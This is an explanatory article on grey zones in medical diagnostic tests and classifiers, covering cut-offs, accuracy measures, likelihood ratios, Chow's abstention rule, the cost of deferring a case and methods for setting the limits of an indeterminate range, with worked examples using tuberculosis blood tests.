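# Grey zones in medical classification: withholding an answer on borderline cases or deciding every case

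## Scores, cut-offs and the different kinds of non-answer

Medical classification uses a measurement to state whether a patient has a condition. Most laboratory tests and nearly all diagnostic machine-learning models first produce a score, a number such as the concentration of a protein in the blood or an estimated probability of disease. A cut-off turns that number into an answer, which is yes if the score is at or above the cut-off and no if it is below. Scores close to the cut-off give the least reliable answers, so some tests have a grey zone, a band of scores between two cut-offs in which the patient gets neither a yes nor a no.

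An employer might screen a hospital worker for latent tuberculosis, an infection that causes no symptoms but can later turn into disease. The QuantiFERON blood test exposes her white blood cells to tuberculosis proteins and measures how much interferon-gamma, an immune signalling protein, they release. A reading of 0.35 international units per millilitre (IU/mL) or more is positive, so if hers is 0.30, she tests negative. But *T-Cell Assays for Tuberculosis Infection* reports that when the same blood was tested twice, the second reading was typically 19% higher than the first, and its figures imply a second reading between 0.31 and 0.42 for a 0.30 sample. A 19% rise would bring hers to 0.36, and her result would be positive. She would then face a chest X-ray and perhaps a course of preventive drugs, though nothing about her had changed.

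Such flips are uncommon except near the cut-off. Metcalfe, Cattamanchi and colleagues (2013), in *Test variability of the QuantiFERON-TB gold in-tube assay in clinical practice*, repeated the measurement on leftover plasma and compared the answers for 366 patients with valid results. The answer changed for 28 (8%), 13 from negative to positive and 15 from positive to negative. For people whose first reading was between 0.25 and 0.80 IU/mL, the normal spread on retesting was ±0.24 IU/mL, so the hospital worker's second reading could normally fall anywhere from 0.06 to 0.54.

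Models that read images can also give conflicting answers on repeat photographs. Kian Ara, Kubíček and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, tested five neural networks that check retinal photographs of premature infants for the swollen, twisted vessels that can require treatment. Among 84 pairs of neighbouring photographs of the same eye, between 11 and 18 pairs fell on opposite sides of the cut-off, depending on the network. The photographs came from only eight infants. They also differed in focus and coverage, so the comparison is less strict than running one blood sample twice. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, an earlier test of skin-cancer models, found conflicting answers on repeat photographs for 24 of 79 lesions.

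### The accuracy measures on one invented table

Suppose a model estimates the probability of disease for each of 1,000 patients, and doctors then use a reference standard, such as a biopsy, to determine who has it. The reference standard is the best method available, and doctors take its result as the truth, though it may be wrong. The glossary to the EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, a page of guidance on reporting diagnostic studies, reserves the term "gold standard" for a reference standard that is free of error.

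| Score | Patients | Disease present | Disease absent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 | 1 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 6 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 36 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 200 in 1,000, or 20%. With a cut-off at 20%, the last three groups get a yes and the first two a no, and the five rows collapse into the two-by-two table in which most diagnostic studies report their results:

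| Answer | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 170 true positives | 130 false positives |
| No | 30 false negatives | 670 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who get a yes (170 of 200, or 85%). Specificity is the share of patients without it who get a no (670 of 800, about 84%). A patient with a result wants to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of yes answers that are right (170 of 300, about 57%), and the negative predictive value is the share of no answers that are right (670 of 700, about 96%). Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 60%, false positives fall from 130 to 50, while missed cases rise from 30 to 50.

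A likelihood ratio compares how often a result occurs in people with the disease and in people without it. A yes occurs in 85% of the first group and about 16% of the second, which gives a ratio of 5.2. The ratio converts the odds of disease before the test into the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

At 20% prevalence, the odds of disease before the test are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 5.2 gives 1.3 to 1, which is the 57% already found. In a population where only 2% have the disease, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity has a positive predictive value of about 10%. The last column of the larger table gives the ratio for each individual score. A score of 20% has a ratio of exactly 1, so it leaves the patient's probability of disease at the prevalence.

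Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The invented model is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 patients scored at 60% are ill, and the other rows match in the same way. If the model halved all its scores, it would rank the patients just as well, but its probabilities would be wrong. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two real British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that ranked patients almost equally well. At a cut-off of 20%, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206. A grey zone defined by probability, say from 10% to 20%, would also contain different patients under the two models.

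Where to set a single cut-off is a medical judgement about harm. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) discuss a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They explain that the often recommended cut-off of 10% means being willing to perform advanced surgery on up to nine women with benign tumours for each woman with a malignant one. Clinicians from different countries named cut-offs from 5% to 40%.

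### Failed tests and valid results in between

A patient can leave without a yes or a no for different reasons, and the usual terms don't clearly separate them. For example, two tuberculosis blood tests are sold in the United States. According to CDC's *Clinical Testing Guidance for Tuberculosis*, laboratories report the current QuantiFERON test as positive, negative or indeterminate, and T-SPOT.TB as positive, negative, borderline or invalid. QIAGEN's *QuantiFERON-TB Gold Plus test result interpretation*, the maker's table, defines "indeterminate" by the control tubes. Either the background signal was too high, or the tube that should provoke a response in anyone failed to do so. An indeterminate result therefore doesn't mean that the patient's value was close to the 0.35 cut-off, and the hospital worker with a value of 0.30 is reported as negative.

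*Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (Simel, Feussner and colleagues, 1987) sorts non-answers into the three types in its title. An uninterpretable result comes from a test that did not meet the minimum standard for adequacy. An intermediate result comes from an adequate test, and its likelihood ratio lies between those of a negative and a positive result. An indeterminate result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it adds no information. If the invented model's scores counted as a no only at 2% and as a yes only from 60%, a score of 10% would be intermediate and a score of 20% indeterminate.

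Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, observe that published studies often blur that last, fine distinction by using the terms interchangeably. Their own coarser distinction, between invalid and valid inconclusive results, is the one that matters for grey zones. A urine culture overgrown in transit is invalid, as is an ultrasound scan on which the appendix is hidden behind the bowel. A valid inconclusive result is a proper measurement that falls between positive and negative. Their examples include the blood marker BNP in breathless patients, where one research group read values below 167 ng/L as no heart failure, values above 462 as heart failure, and the range between as neither. "Indeterminate" is the natural short name for any valid result in a grey zone, and "invalid" for a failed test, although QuantiFERON's own labels are the other way round.

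Repeating a failed test is more likely to help when the failure had nothing to do with the disease, as with a contaminated culture. Other failures depend on the patient's condition. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of heart ultrasound in which heavy calcification of the valve made the image unreadable. The failure was itself a sign of the patient's condition, and a second scan would probably fail too.

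Shinkins and colleagues expect valid results to be the same when a test is repeated, apart from measurement error and change over time. Both have a large effect near a cut-off. *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping* reports on an algorithm that sorted photographs into normal, indeterminate and precancer. Of 264 women whose first photograph was indeterminate, 89 got a definite answer from a second photograph taken at the same visit. Another 86 women went from a definite answer to an indeterminate one, so the indeterminate group stayed about the same size. Longer gaps between tests add real change in the patient to measurement error. In *A detailed analysis of borderline results in the QuantiFERON-TB Gold-Plus assay*, Shin, Ha and colleagues (2025) followed 15 untreated people through five tests after an initial borderline result. Seven had results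 that changed, including one person who went from negative to positive, back to negative, and then to positive twice.

Averaging the readings works better than replacing the first with the second. Averaging four independent readings halves the random scatter, but it does not remove a systematic shift, such as the 19% rise on retesting. It also cannot help where the score itself is uninformative. For example, breathless patients with and without heart failure can both have a true BNP of 300 ng/L, so measuring it more precisely would not distinguish them.

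### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

In machine learning, a classifier's ability to withhold an answer is called a reject option, and withholding an answer is called rejection or abstention. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides rejection by cause. In ambiguity rejection, the case lies in a region where the model cannot learn the correct relation between the inputs and the disease, typically because ill and healthy patients look alike there. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike anything in the training data.

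A grey zone handles the first kind, ambiguity, by withholding an answer when the score is near the cut-off. It can miss unfamiliar cases because their scores may be far from the cut-off. A model trained on adults, for instance, may give a child's scan a score of 2% or 98%. Detecting novelty requires a separate check that compares the new case with the training data, and medical work often omits this check. *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025), for example, mainly targets ambiguity and suggests novelty as a direction for later research.

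More training data often do not resolve ambiguity. If the inputs lack the fact that separates ill from healthy patients, a million more patients with the same inputs will overlap in the same way, and only a new kind of information, such as a different test, will separate them. Hendrickx and colleagues add a second cause of ambiguity that more data cannot fix. The model may be too simple for the true pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curved boundary, and then a richer model is needed. More data do resolve novelty if they include the missing kind of patient, although a strange input from a broken sensor calls for a repeated measurement instead. In either case, new training data improve only the next version of the model, which comes too late for the patient in the clinic today.

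Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, put this difference into mathematics. They split the expected error on a case, *T*, into two parts:

*T* = *A* + *E*

*A* is the error that would remain even for a predictor with full knowledge of how inputs and disease are related (aleatoric uncertainty). *E* is the extra error from having learned from limited data (epistemic uncertainty), also called regret. Two patients might both score 50%. The first resembles thousands of past patients, half of whom were ill. Either answer would be wrong half the time, even with full knowledge, so *A* is 0.5 and *E* is 0. The second belongs to a group that was rare in the training data, and their true risk might equally well be 10% or 90%. The model is again wrong half the time, but knowing the true risk would reduce the error to one in ten, so *A* is 0.1 and *E* is 0.4.

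An ordinary reject rule withholds the answer when *T* exceeds a set limit and treats the two patients alike. Franc and Paplham propose a rule that uses only *E*. With a limit of 0.2, for example, it would answer for the first patient and abstain on the second. This is useful for deciding where to collect more data but less useful to a doctor, since the first patient's answer is still a coin toss. Their split also assumes that the model can represent the true pattern, so it does not cover the survey's too-simple model. They illustrate the split on a toy regression with ten training examples.

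### Deciding every case or leaving some undecided

Once invalid results are excluded, every remaining patient has a score, which can be used in two ways. One is a forced decision, which gives every patient a yes or a no. In the invented table, applying a single cut-off of 20% to all 1,000 patients produces 160 errors, of which 30 are missed cases and 130 are false alarms.

The alternative is to use a grey zone. The model classifies a case as negative only at 2% and as positive only at 60% or above, and abstains in between. It decides 700 cases, a coverage of 70%, and makes 60 errors, of which 10 are missed cases and 50 are false alarms. Comparing these 60 errors directly with the 160 under the first policy would make the grey zone look better than it is, because the 60 come from fewer and easier patients. The other 300 patients, 40 of whom have the disease, get an indeterminate result. They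 may go home without an answer, or their cases may be deferred, which means passed to a specified next step such as a clinician or a second test.

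## When withholding an answer is better than forcing one

A fair comparison of the two policies must count all 1,000 patients, including the 300 with an indeterminate result. It requires three values: the harm of a false positive (C_FP), the harm of a false negative (C_FN), and the harm or expense of one undecided case (d, the abstention cost). All three must be in the same unit, such as money or days of healthy life, and correct answers count as zero. The best action for a patient is then the one with the lowest expected harm at that patient's probability of disease, p.

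### The cut-off when every patient gets an answer

A no is wrong only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. A yes is wrong only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Yes is the cheaper answer when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and solving for p gives the cut-off:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The cut-off depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. If a missed case is four times as bad (C_FP = 1, C_FN = 4), the cut-off is 1/5, or 0.2. It is 0.5 only when the two errors are equally bad.

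Medical textbooks teach the same formula with different symbols. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, gives the treatment threshold as C/(C + B), where C is the loss from treating a healthy person and B is the benefit of treating an ill one, which is lost when a case is missed. The teaching slides *Treatment Thresholds & Value of Information* apply it to the decision whether to give blood thinners for a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. On a scale where 1 is the best outcome, treating a patient who has no clot loses 0.008, and leaving a clot untreated loses 0.24. The cut-off is therefore 0.008/0.248, or about 3%, and a doctor who accepts those numbers should treat any patient whose chance of having a clot is higher than that.

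### Adding a third action

Abstaining costs d whatever the patient's true condition. A no is cheaper than abstaining when p × C_FN < d, and a yes is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP < d. Rearranging the two conditions gives the complete rule:

- no if p is below d/C_FN
- yes if p is above 1 − d/C_FP
- abstain in between

With C_FP = 1, C_FN = 4 and d = 0.4, the grey zone runs from 0.1 to 0.6. The expected cost per patient at each score of the invented model is:

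| Score | Cost of a no | Cost of a yes | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.40 | No |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | No or abstain |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Abstain |
| 60% | 2.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes or abstain |
| 90% | 3.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Yes |

The zone runs from 0.1 to 0.6, so it is centred on neither 0.5 nor the forced cut-off of 0.2. A missed case does more harm than a false alarm, so answering no becomes risky as soon as p rises a little, while the expected loss from answering yes stays fairly low until p has fallen a long way. A designer who took "uncertain" to mean "close to 50%" and set the zone from 0.4 to 0.6 would force an answer on patients at 20%, for whom either answer has twice the expected loss of abstaining.

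A grey zone exists only if its lower limit is below its upper limit, which means

d < C_FP × C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN)

In the example the right-hand side is 4/5, or 0.8. This is also the expected cost of either answer at the forced cut-off, where a forced decision is at its most expensive. If abstaining costs more than that, it is too expensive for every patient. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, derives the condition and shows that when it fails, the cheapest classifier is an ordinary one with a single cut-off. (The paper calls the limit the harmonic mean of the two error costs, but it is half of that.)

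The rule is named after C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best way to trade errors against rejected cases. Chow gave all errors the same cost. With that cost set at 1, the grey zone runs from d to 1 − d, so it is centred on 0.5 and disappears once d reaches 0.5. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) extends the rule to any table of costs, and the limits above are a special case of its formulas.

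For the 1,000 invented patients, forcing an answer with a cutoff of 20% costs 120 for missed cases and 130 for false alarms, or 250 in all. The grey zone costs 40 for missed cases, 50 for false alarms and 120 for abstentions, or 210 in all. The entire saving comes from the 100 patients at 20%. For the 200 patients at 10%, abstaining costs the same as answering no, so a clinic short of appointments could answer no for all of them without raising the total cost.

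Abstention also lowered the average cost on real data. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), a benchmark covering several fields, set the cost of a false alarm at 1, a missed case at 10 and a human review at 0.5. The average cost per case was 0.313 with abstention and 0.510 with the best cut-off that decided every case. By the formula, abstention can lower the average cost only if a review costs less than 10/11, or about 0.91, and the benchmark's review cost was well below that limit.

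If the probabilities are right and the grey zone's limits suit the losses involved, the option to abstain cannot increase the expected loss, because the best policy can leave the grey zone empty. It can increase the loss when the limits stay fixed while d changes. The invented grey zone produces a higher loss than forced decisions once d exceeds 0.53, although a narrower zone would still reduce the loss for d up to 0.8. *Safe to Stop?* (2026), a study of AI agents that gather clinical evidence step by step and then diagnose, kept the agents' decisions fixed and changed only the penalty for deferral. The deferring controller had a lower loss than letting the agent stop and answer when the penalty was 10, but a higher loss when it was 25.

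### What happens after the abstention

The choice between yes and no matters least at the forced cut-off of 20%, where either answer has an expected loss of 0.8, but better information helps most there. A free and perfect test would reduce the expected loss by 0.8 for a patient at 20%, but by only 0.08 for a patient at 2% and 0.1 for one at 90%, because the right answer for those two is already fairly safe.

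An abstention captures none of that value by itself. If a patient at 20% goes home with an indeterminate result and nobody follows it up, the patient is untreated, exactly as after a no, and the expected cost is still 0.8. The figure of 0.4 for d assumed that something useful would follow. Suppose that it is a second test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, and that the test costs 0.1. Then

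d = 0.1 + p × 0.1 × 4 + (1 − p) × 0.1 × 1

The second term is the cost of the ill patients the second test misses, and the third is the cost of its false alarms. At 20%, d is 0.26, about a third of the cost of a forced answer. If the second test were no better than a coin toss, d would be 0.9, and forcing an answer would have a lower cost. With the more accurate test, the grey zone runs from about 5% to 62%.

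Doctors face a similar three-way choice between withholding treatment, testing and treating. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, derives one probability of disease below which a doctor should withhold treatment and another above which the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worth doing only between the two. The National Academies chapter concludes from this model that doctors should order a test only if its result could move the patient across the treatment threshold. Its example is a patient with typical angina, chest pain brought on by exertion, who has a 90% probability of coronary artery disease. A normal exercise test lowers that to 76%, but most doctors would still treat, so the test wouldn't change their decision.

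The second test often produces a score too, and the best cut-off for that score depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that analyses which ignore this and give the test one fixed sensitivity and specificity make the testing range too narrow. By that argument, the range from 5% to 62% would also be too narrow if the second test gave a graded result.

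No real test can be more beneficial than a perfect one, and it can be much less so. In a second example from the teaching slides, 16% of patients die if doctors treat everyone and 24% if they treat no one. A perfect, harmless test would reduce deaths to 12%, saving 40 lives per 1,000 patients compared with treating everyone. An imperfect test with risks of its own reduces deaths only to 15.7%, saving 3 per 1,000.

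Some further steps improve decisions much more than others. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) analysed breast cancer data revealed in three stages, using a cut-off of 1/6, which treats a missed case as five times as bad as a false alarm. The expected loss from wrong decisions fell from 0.154 at the first stage to 0.142 at the second and 0.086 with the full pathology review. Stopping after the second stage would have gained little, but waiting for the third was worthwhile given the illustrative burden the study assigned to each stage.

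The clearest comparison of abstaining with and without a next step comes from outside medicine. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) studied vehicles that weigh one another's reports of road hazards. Vehicles that did nothing when the reports were inconclusive missed more hazards than vehicles using a rule that forced a decision. But vehicles that waited for more reports, and made a best guess if the evidence was still inconclusive at the end, had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than those using the forced rule. The paper concludes that abstention is "a waiting state with a resolution policy".

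The next step also has to suit the reason for the doubt. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) concerns language models that diagnose from incomplete case notes. A model that abstains can either ask for one more piece of evidence or hand the case to a clinician. Asking makes sense when a missing fact would settle the case. Each action has its own penalty, so a single d for both would be a rough average.

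### The case for always deciding and the case for a third answer

The argument for forced decisions can be set out in four steps:

1. At any given moment, a patient is either receiving treatment or not.
2. An indeterminate result doesn't create a third condition. Waiting is itself an action, and for the time being it has the same effects as not treating.
3. The costs of the two errors determine which action is better at every probability, except at the cut-off itself, where both are equally good.
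4. So a yes or a no always identifies a best action, and withholding it only hides the choice or leaves it to chance.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and they expose a failing in tests that return "indeterminate" with no instructions. The third step is weaker because it compares treating now only with never treating, and omits the option of waiting until next week to decide with more information. If no more information can arrive before the choice becomes final, this omission is harmless and the conclusion follows.

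The argument for a third answer is that some decisions can wait with limited harm or expense. During the wait, a test, a specialist or the course of the illness may provide information that could change the decision. The expected benefit of waiting is the harm from errors that this information would prevent, and it is greatest near the cut-off. Where this benefit outweighs the harm and expense of waiting and testing, the patient is better off without an immediate answer. The argument depends on useful information arriving.

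The two arguments are therefore compatible. They use the same arithmetic but differ on the factual question of whether a good enough next step exists for the patient. In *How to reduce diagnostic error*, Fanshawe and Vazquez-Montes argue for what they call a neutral zone, which restricts firm diagnoses to people whose probability is high or low enough and directs further tests to those who need them. They add that these tests cost money, so a large neutral zone can raise the total cost of diagnosis.

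They also value the explicit acknowledgement of uncertainty. This is a weaker reason for a grey zone, because a laboratory can distinguish a yes at 21% from a yes at 99% by printing the probability next to the answer.

### Reporting only the probability

The biostatistician Frank Harrell would go further and drop the classification. In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), he argues that a classifier combines two tasks that should be separate. Data analysts should estimate the probability of disease, but the choice of what to do about it depends on how bad each kind of error would be, which varies with the patient and the clinician. A built-in cut-off applies the same weighting of errors for everyone who uses the model.

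Harrell also rejects the claim that doctors need a yes or a no because they must eventually act. Often the best decision in the middle range is "no decision; get more data". Many actions are reversible, as when a doctor starts a drug at a low dose and reconsiders later. A probability also gives the chance of error. If a patient with a 10% probability of disease goes untreated, the chance that this is a mistake is 10%. The objection to fixed cut-offs applies equally to a fixed grey zone, since both of its limits depend on someone's estimate of how bad each kind of error would be.

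*Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* supports the premise that the harm of a wrong decision varies from patient to patient. In its model, the threshold depends on how patients value their current health as well as on the probability of disease. At the same probability, someone who already feels very ill may reasonably accept a risky treatment that someone in good health would refuse.

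One reply is that a probability is useful only to someone who can weigh the consequences. Bontempi (2022) argues that more accurate predictions lead to better decisions only if the decision maker fully knows the utility of each possible action, and that researchers have neglected estimating those utilities. A junior doctor who reads "17%" without knowing how harmful a missed case would be may do worse than one who follows a sensible rule.

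The other reply is that some practical situations require a fixed rule. A laboratory has to decide in advance which samples to rerun. A screening programme has to decide which of many thousands of people to recall, and it can't discuss each person's values first. An automated defibrillator must either advise a shock or not, and showing a bystander a probability would be useless. Harrell allows for forced choices where the signal is strong and the truth is clear-cut, as in reading printed letters, when users may have no time to think about close calls. His exception covers some devices but not a blood test whose results overlap between ill and healthy people.

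Harrell's objection is strongest when a clinician sees the patient, knows the alternatives and has time to discuss them. Without such a clinician, withholding the cut-off only leaves whoever writes the next instruction to decide how to weigh false positives against false negatives. If a rule is published with that weighting stated and the probability reported alongside, others can at least disagree with it.

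### An emergency and a slow disease

The National Academies chapter describes patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism who are allergic to the contrast agent used in the definitive X-ray of the lung arteries. Doctors must decide whether to treat them without that X-ray, and many say they would give blood thinners at a probability of embolism as low as 5% to 10%. Always deciding is right here, because a grey zone would only delay treatment, and the clot could kill the patient in the meantime. Reporting the probability alone is workable, but treatment would still depend on each doctor's threshold. A doctor with a 5% threshold would give the drug to a patient at 7%, while a doctor with a 10% threshold would not.

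Urgency doesn't always rule out abstention. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Uncertainty-Aware and Abstention-Enabled Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2026) describes a system that reads brain scans and gives no answer when its uncertainty exceeds a set limit, much as a clinician might ask for an expert opinion. A stroke destroys brain tissue by the minute, but abstaining is still worthwhile if a radiologist can look at the scan at once. If no radiologist is on duty, abstaining may do more harm than a wrong answer. The decision to abstain should therefore depend on who is available as well as on how uncertain the system is.

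The hospital worker with a tuberculosis reading of 0.30 is in the opposite position. For a healthy adult without symptoms, waiting a few weeks for a second reading carries little risk. With d so small, a third answer is clearly better than the plain negative she receives, as long as someone books the second test. The National Academies chapter counts observing a patient's course as a way of getting more information, but that works only if somebody checks the patient again. Reporting her exact reading without an answer would serve her well if an occupational physician read it and knew how unstable such readings are. But if her employer screens several thousand people, it needs a rule for deciding whom to recall.

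### Wrong probabilities and unequal costs of waiting

Chow's rule compares a probability with two fixed limits, so it goes wrong when the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the invented model halves all its scores. Patients with a real risk of 60% or 90% now score 30% or 45%, inside the grey zone of 10% to 60%. Those with a real risk of 10% score 5% and get a no. The model never answers yes. It still decides 700 of the 1,000 cases, and its errors fall from 60 to 30, but all 30 are missed cases and the total cost rises from 210 to 240. The increase comes entirely from the 100 patients with a real risk of 90%, who now wait for a further step instead of getting a yes.

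Scores that rank cases well can still have this problem, but recalibrating them would fix it completely. Random errors in the probabilities are harder to deal with. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate rejection threshold for each class.

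A grey zone also needs accurate probabilities at both of its boundaries, whereas a forced decision needs them at only one cut-off. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, using a model that predicts when a river is too warm for migrating salmon. They set penalties of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review, which put days with a 1% to 67% predicted chance of being too warm in the grey zone. Chow's rule, applied to the model's own probabilities, gave a penalty of 0.416 per day, compared with 0.596 for a cost-sensitive automatic cut-off. A more elaborate method of estimating the model's errors ranked them slightly better, but its penalty was 0.567 and it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. It had to estimate risks of around 1% from 1,195 training cases, of which only about 8% were errors.

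The abstention cost also differs between patients, often depending on whether they are ill, because delay mostly harms those who need treatment. Pietraszek and Hu both allow for this by using separate abstention costs for ill and healthy patients. Suppose the abstention cost is 1.2 for an ill patient and 0.2 for a healthy one. In the invented population, where 20% are ill, the average is still 0.4, but the grey zone now runs from about 7% to 40% instead of from 10% to 60%. A patient with a 50% probability of illness should now get a yes at once, because illness is too likely to risk delaying treatment.

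The harm from a delay also depends on the patient's circumstances. It would be greater if the hospital worker were about to start a drug that suppresses the immune system, because such drugs make a latent infection more likely to turn into disease. For a patient who lives far from the clinic and may never return, d could exceed 0.8, and giving the answer with the lower expected harm would then be better than offering an appointment. Using the same grey zone for everyone would mean that patients like the hospital worker wait too long and those who don't return never get an answer.

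Error costs are sometimes hard to separate from the probability. *The threshold model revisited* points out that the classic model fails when the "disease" is defined by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, because the same harm then enters both the probability and the costs. This applies to a model that predicts heart attacks within ten years.

Developers often can't put a number on d. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that errors and abstentions may be measured in different units, such as years of life and hours of a specialist's time. Pietraszek found that the value of d strongly affected how many cases went undecided. A developer can instead set a target error rate or a target coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that both lead to the same form of rule, which abstains when the expected loss from an error exceeds a limit.

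## How the limits of a grey zone are set

Calculating the limits of a grey zone directly requires values for the harm done by wrong answers and by withheld ones, which diagnostic researchers seldom have. Their methods instead start from either a required level of accuracy or the scores that are least informative about the disease. *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* (Landsheer, 2018) compares three of these methods on data from 75 women who were carriers of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys, and 134 women who were not. The score is the blood level of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. The carrier has the higher level in 87% of random pairs of one carrier and one non-carrier, so the test is useful but the two groups overlap.

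### Fixing sensitivity and specificity in advance

The oldest of the three methods is the two-graph receiver operating characteristic, or TG-ROC. Greiner and colleagues (1995), in *A modified ROC analysis for the selection of cutoff values*, developed it on an antibody test for the bacterium that causes Lyme disease, using blood from 50 infected dogs and 44 controls. It works as follows:

1. Calculate sensitivity and specificity at every possible cut-off and plot both against the cut-off. As the cut-off rises, sensitivity falls and specificity rises.
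2. Choose a level of accuracy, usually 90% or 95%.
3. Set the lower limit at the highest cut-off where sensitivity still reaches that level. Scores below it count as a no.
4. Set the upper limit at the lowest cut-off where specificity reaches that level. Scores above it count as a yes.

A level of 95% puts 5% of the carriers below the lower limit and 5% of the non-carriers above the upper one. It leaves 53% of the women between the limits, with no answer.

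Greiner and colleagues also calculate a "valid range proportion", the proportion of the measurement scale that lies outside the grey zone. This can differ from the share of patients who get an answer, because a zone that covers a tenth of the scale can hold half the patients if their scores cluster there.

Neither limit depends on how common the disease is, which makes TG-ROC easy to apply. But 90% and 95% are conventions with no link to what a doctor needs to know, and when the test is weak, they leave most patients without an answer. In Landsheer's second example, a blood test for iron deficiency in 210 children, TG-ROC at 95% puts 72% in the grey zone. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, in *Comparing Methods for Identifying an Intermediate Range of Test Result*, applied it at 90% to 701 British children with suspected serious bacterial infection. With each of three blood markers, 55% to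 64% of the children fell in the grey zone.

A very strong test can exceed the chosen level on both measures at a single cut-off, which puts the lower limit of the grey zone above the upper one. Landsheer (2016) explains in *Interval of Uncertainty* that Greiner's group suggested treating the zone as empty in that case and using one cut-off.

### Working back from the probability a doctor needs

Joël Coste and Jacques Pouchot proposed a method that bases the limits on the probability of disease after the test result. In *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests* (2003), they apply it to the tuberculin skin test and to markers of iron deficiency. The user estimates the probability of disease before the test, then decides how low it must be after a negative result and how high after a positive one. The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the likelihood ratios needed to reach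 those probabilities, and the user then finds the cut-offs that produce those ratios.

For the muscular dystrophy data, Landsheer requires a probability of at most 5% after a no and at least 95% after a yes. The odds before the test are 75 to 134, or 0.56. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so a yes needs a likelihood ratio of 19/0.56, or about 34. A no needs a ratio of about 0.09. Landsheer converts these ratios into a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 97%, sets the two limits as in TG-ROC, and withholds an answer from 42% of the women.

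The two requirements need not be equally strict. In the iron deficiency example, missing an affected child has severe consequences, while treating a healthy one has few side effects. Coste and Pouchot therefore required the probability of deficiency to be no more than 0.1% after a negative result, but accepted 70% after a positive one. If 10% of children are affected, this requires a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 95%, and 88% of the children get no answer.

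Sometimes no cut-off meets the requirement. For the children with suspected infection, Shinkins and colleagues required a probability of infection of 10% after a no and 90% after a yes. None of the three markers had a lower limit that met the 10% requirement, so no child could get a no, and 71% to 83% were undecided. This failure shows that the test cannot do what the doctor wants, whereas TG-ROC would still have produced two limits.

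The probabilities in this method apply to everyone beyond a limit as a group, so the diagnosis of a patient just beyond it may be much less certain. The documentation of *greyzone*, a software function for the method, has an example with 250 ill and 250 healthy people who score from 1 to 5. When the required probability of illness is 10% for a no and 90% for a yes, only a score of 1 is a no and only a score of 5 is a yes, which leaves 299 of the 500 people undecided. If the doctor accepted 80% for a yes, a score of 4 would also count as a yes, because 165 of the 200 people who score 4 or 5 are ill (82.5%). But only 65 of the 99 people who score exactly 4 are ill (66%). Chow's rule avoids this problem by applying its limits to each patient's own probability.

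A published commentary on the method, cited by Landsheer, argued for likelihood ratios instead because they don't depend on prevalence. This matters because patients in the same waiting room can have very different starting probabilities. A score of 60% from the invented model has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises a starting probability of 2% to 11%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 86%. Under limits calculated for the average patient, all three patients would get the same answer. If the laboratory reported the ratio for each band of scores, the doctor could apply it to each patient's starting probability.

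Patients differ in how they react to a test as well as in their starting probability of disease. HIV weakens the reaction to the tuberculin skin test, so limits set on people with healthy immune systems would produce too many false negatives in people with HIV, whatever the prevalence. Likelihood ratios would also be wrong if they were measured in patients who react differently to the test. Using them also requires the doctor to estimate the starting probability and do a multiplication, which fixed limits make unnecessary.

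### Marking the least informative scores

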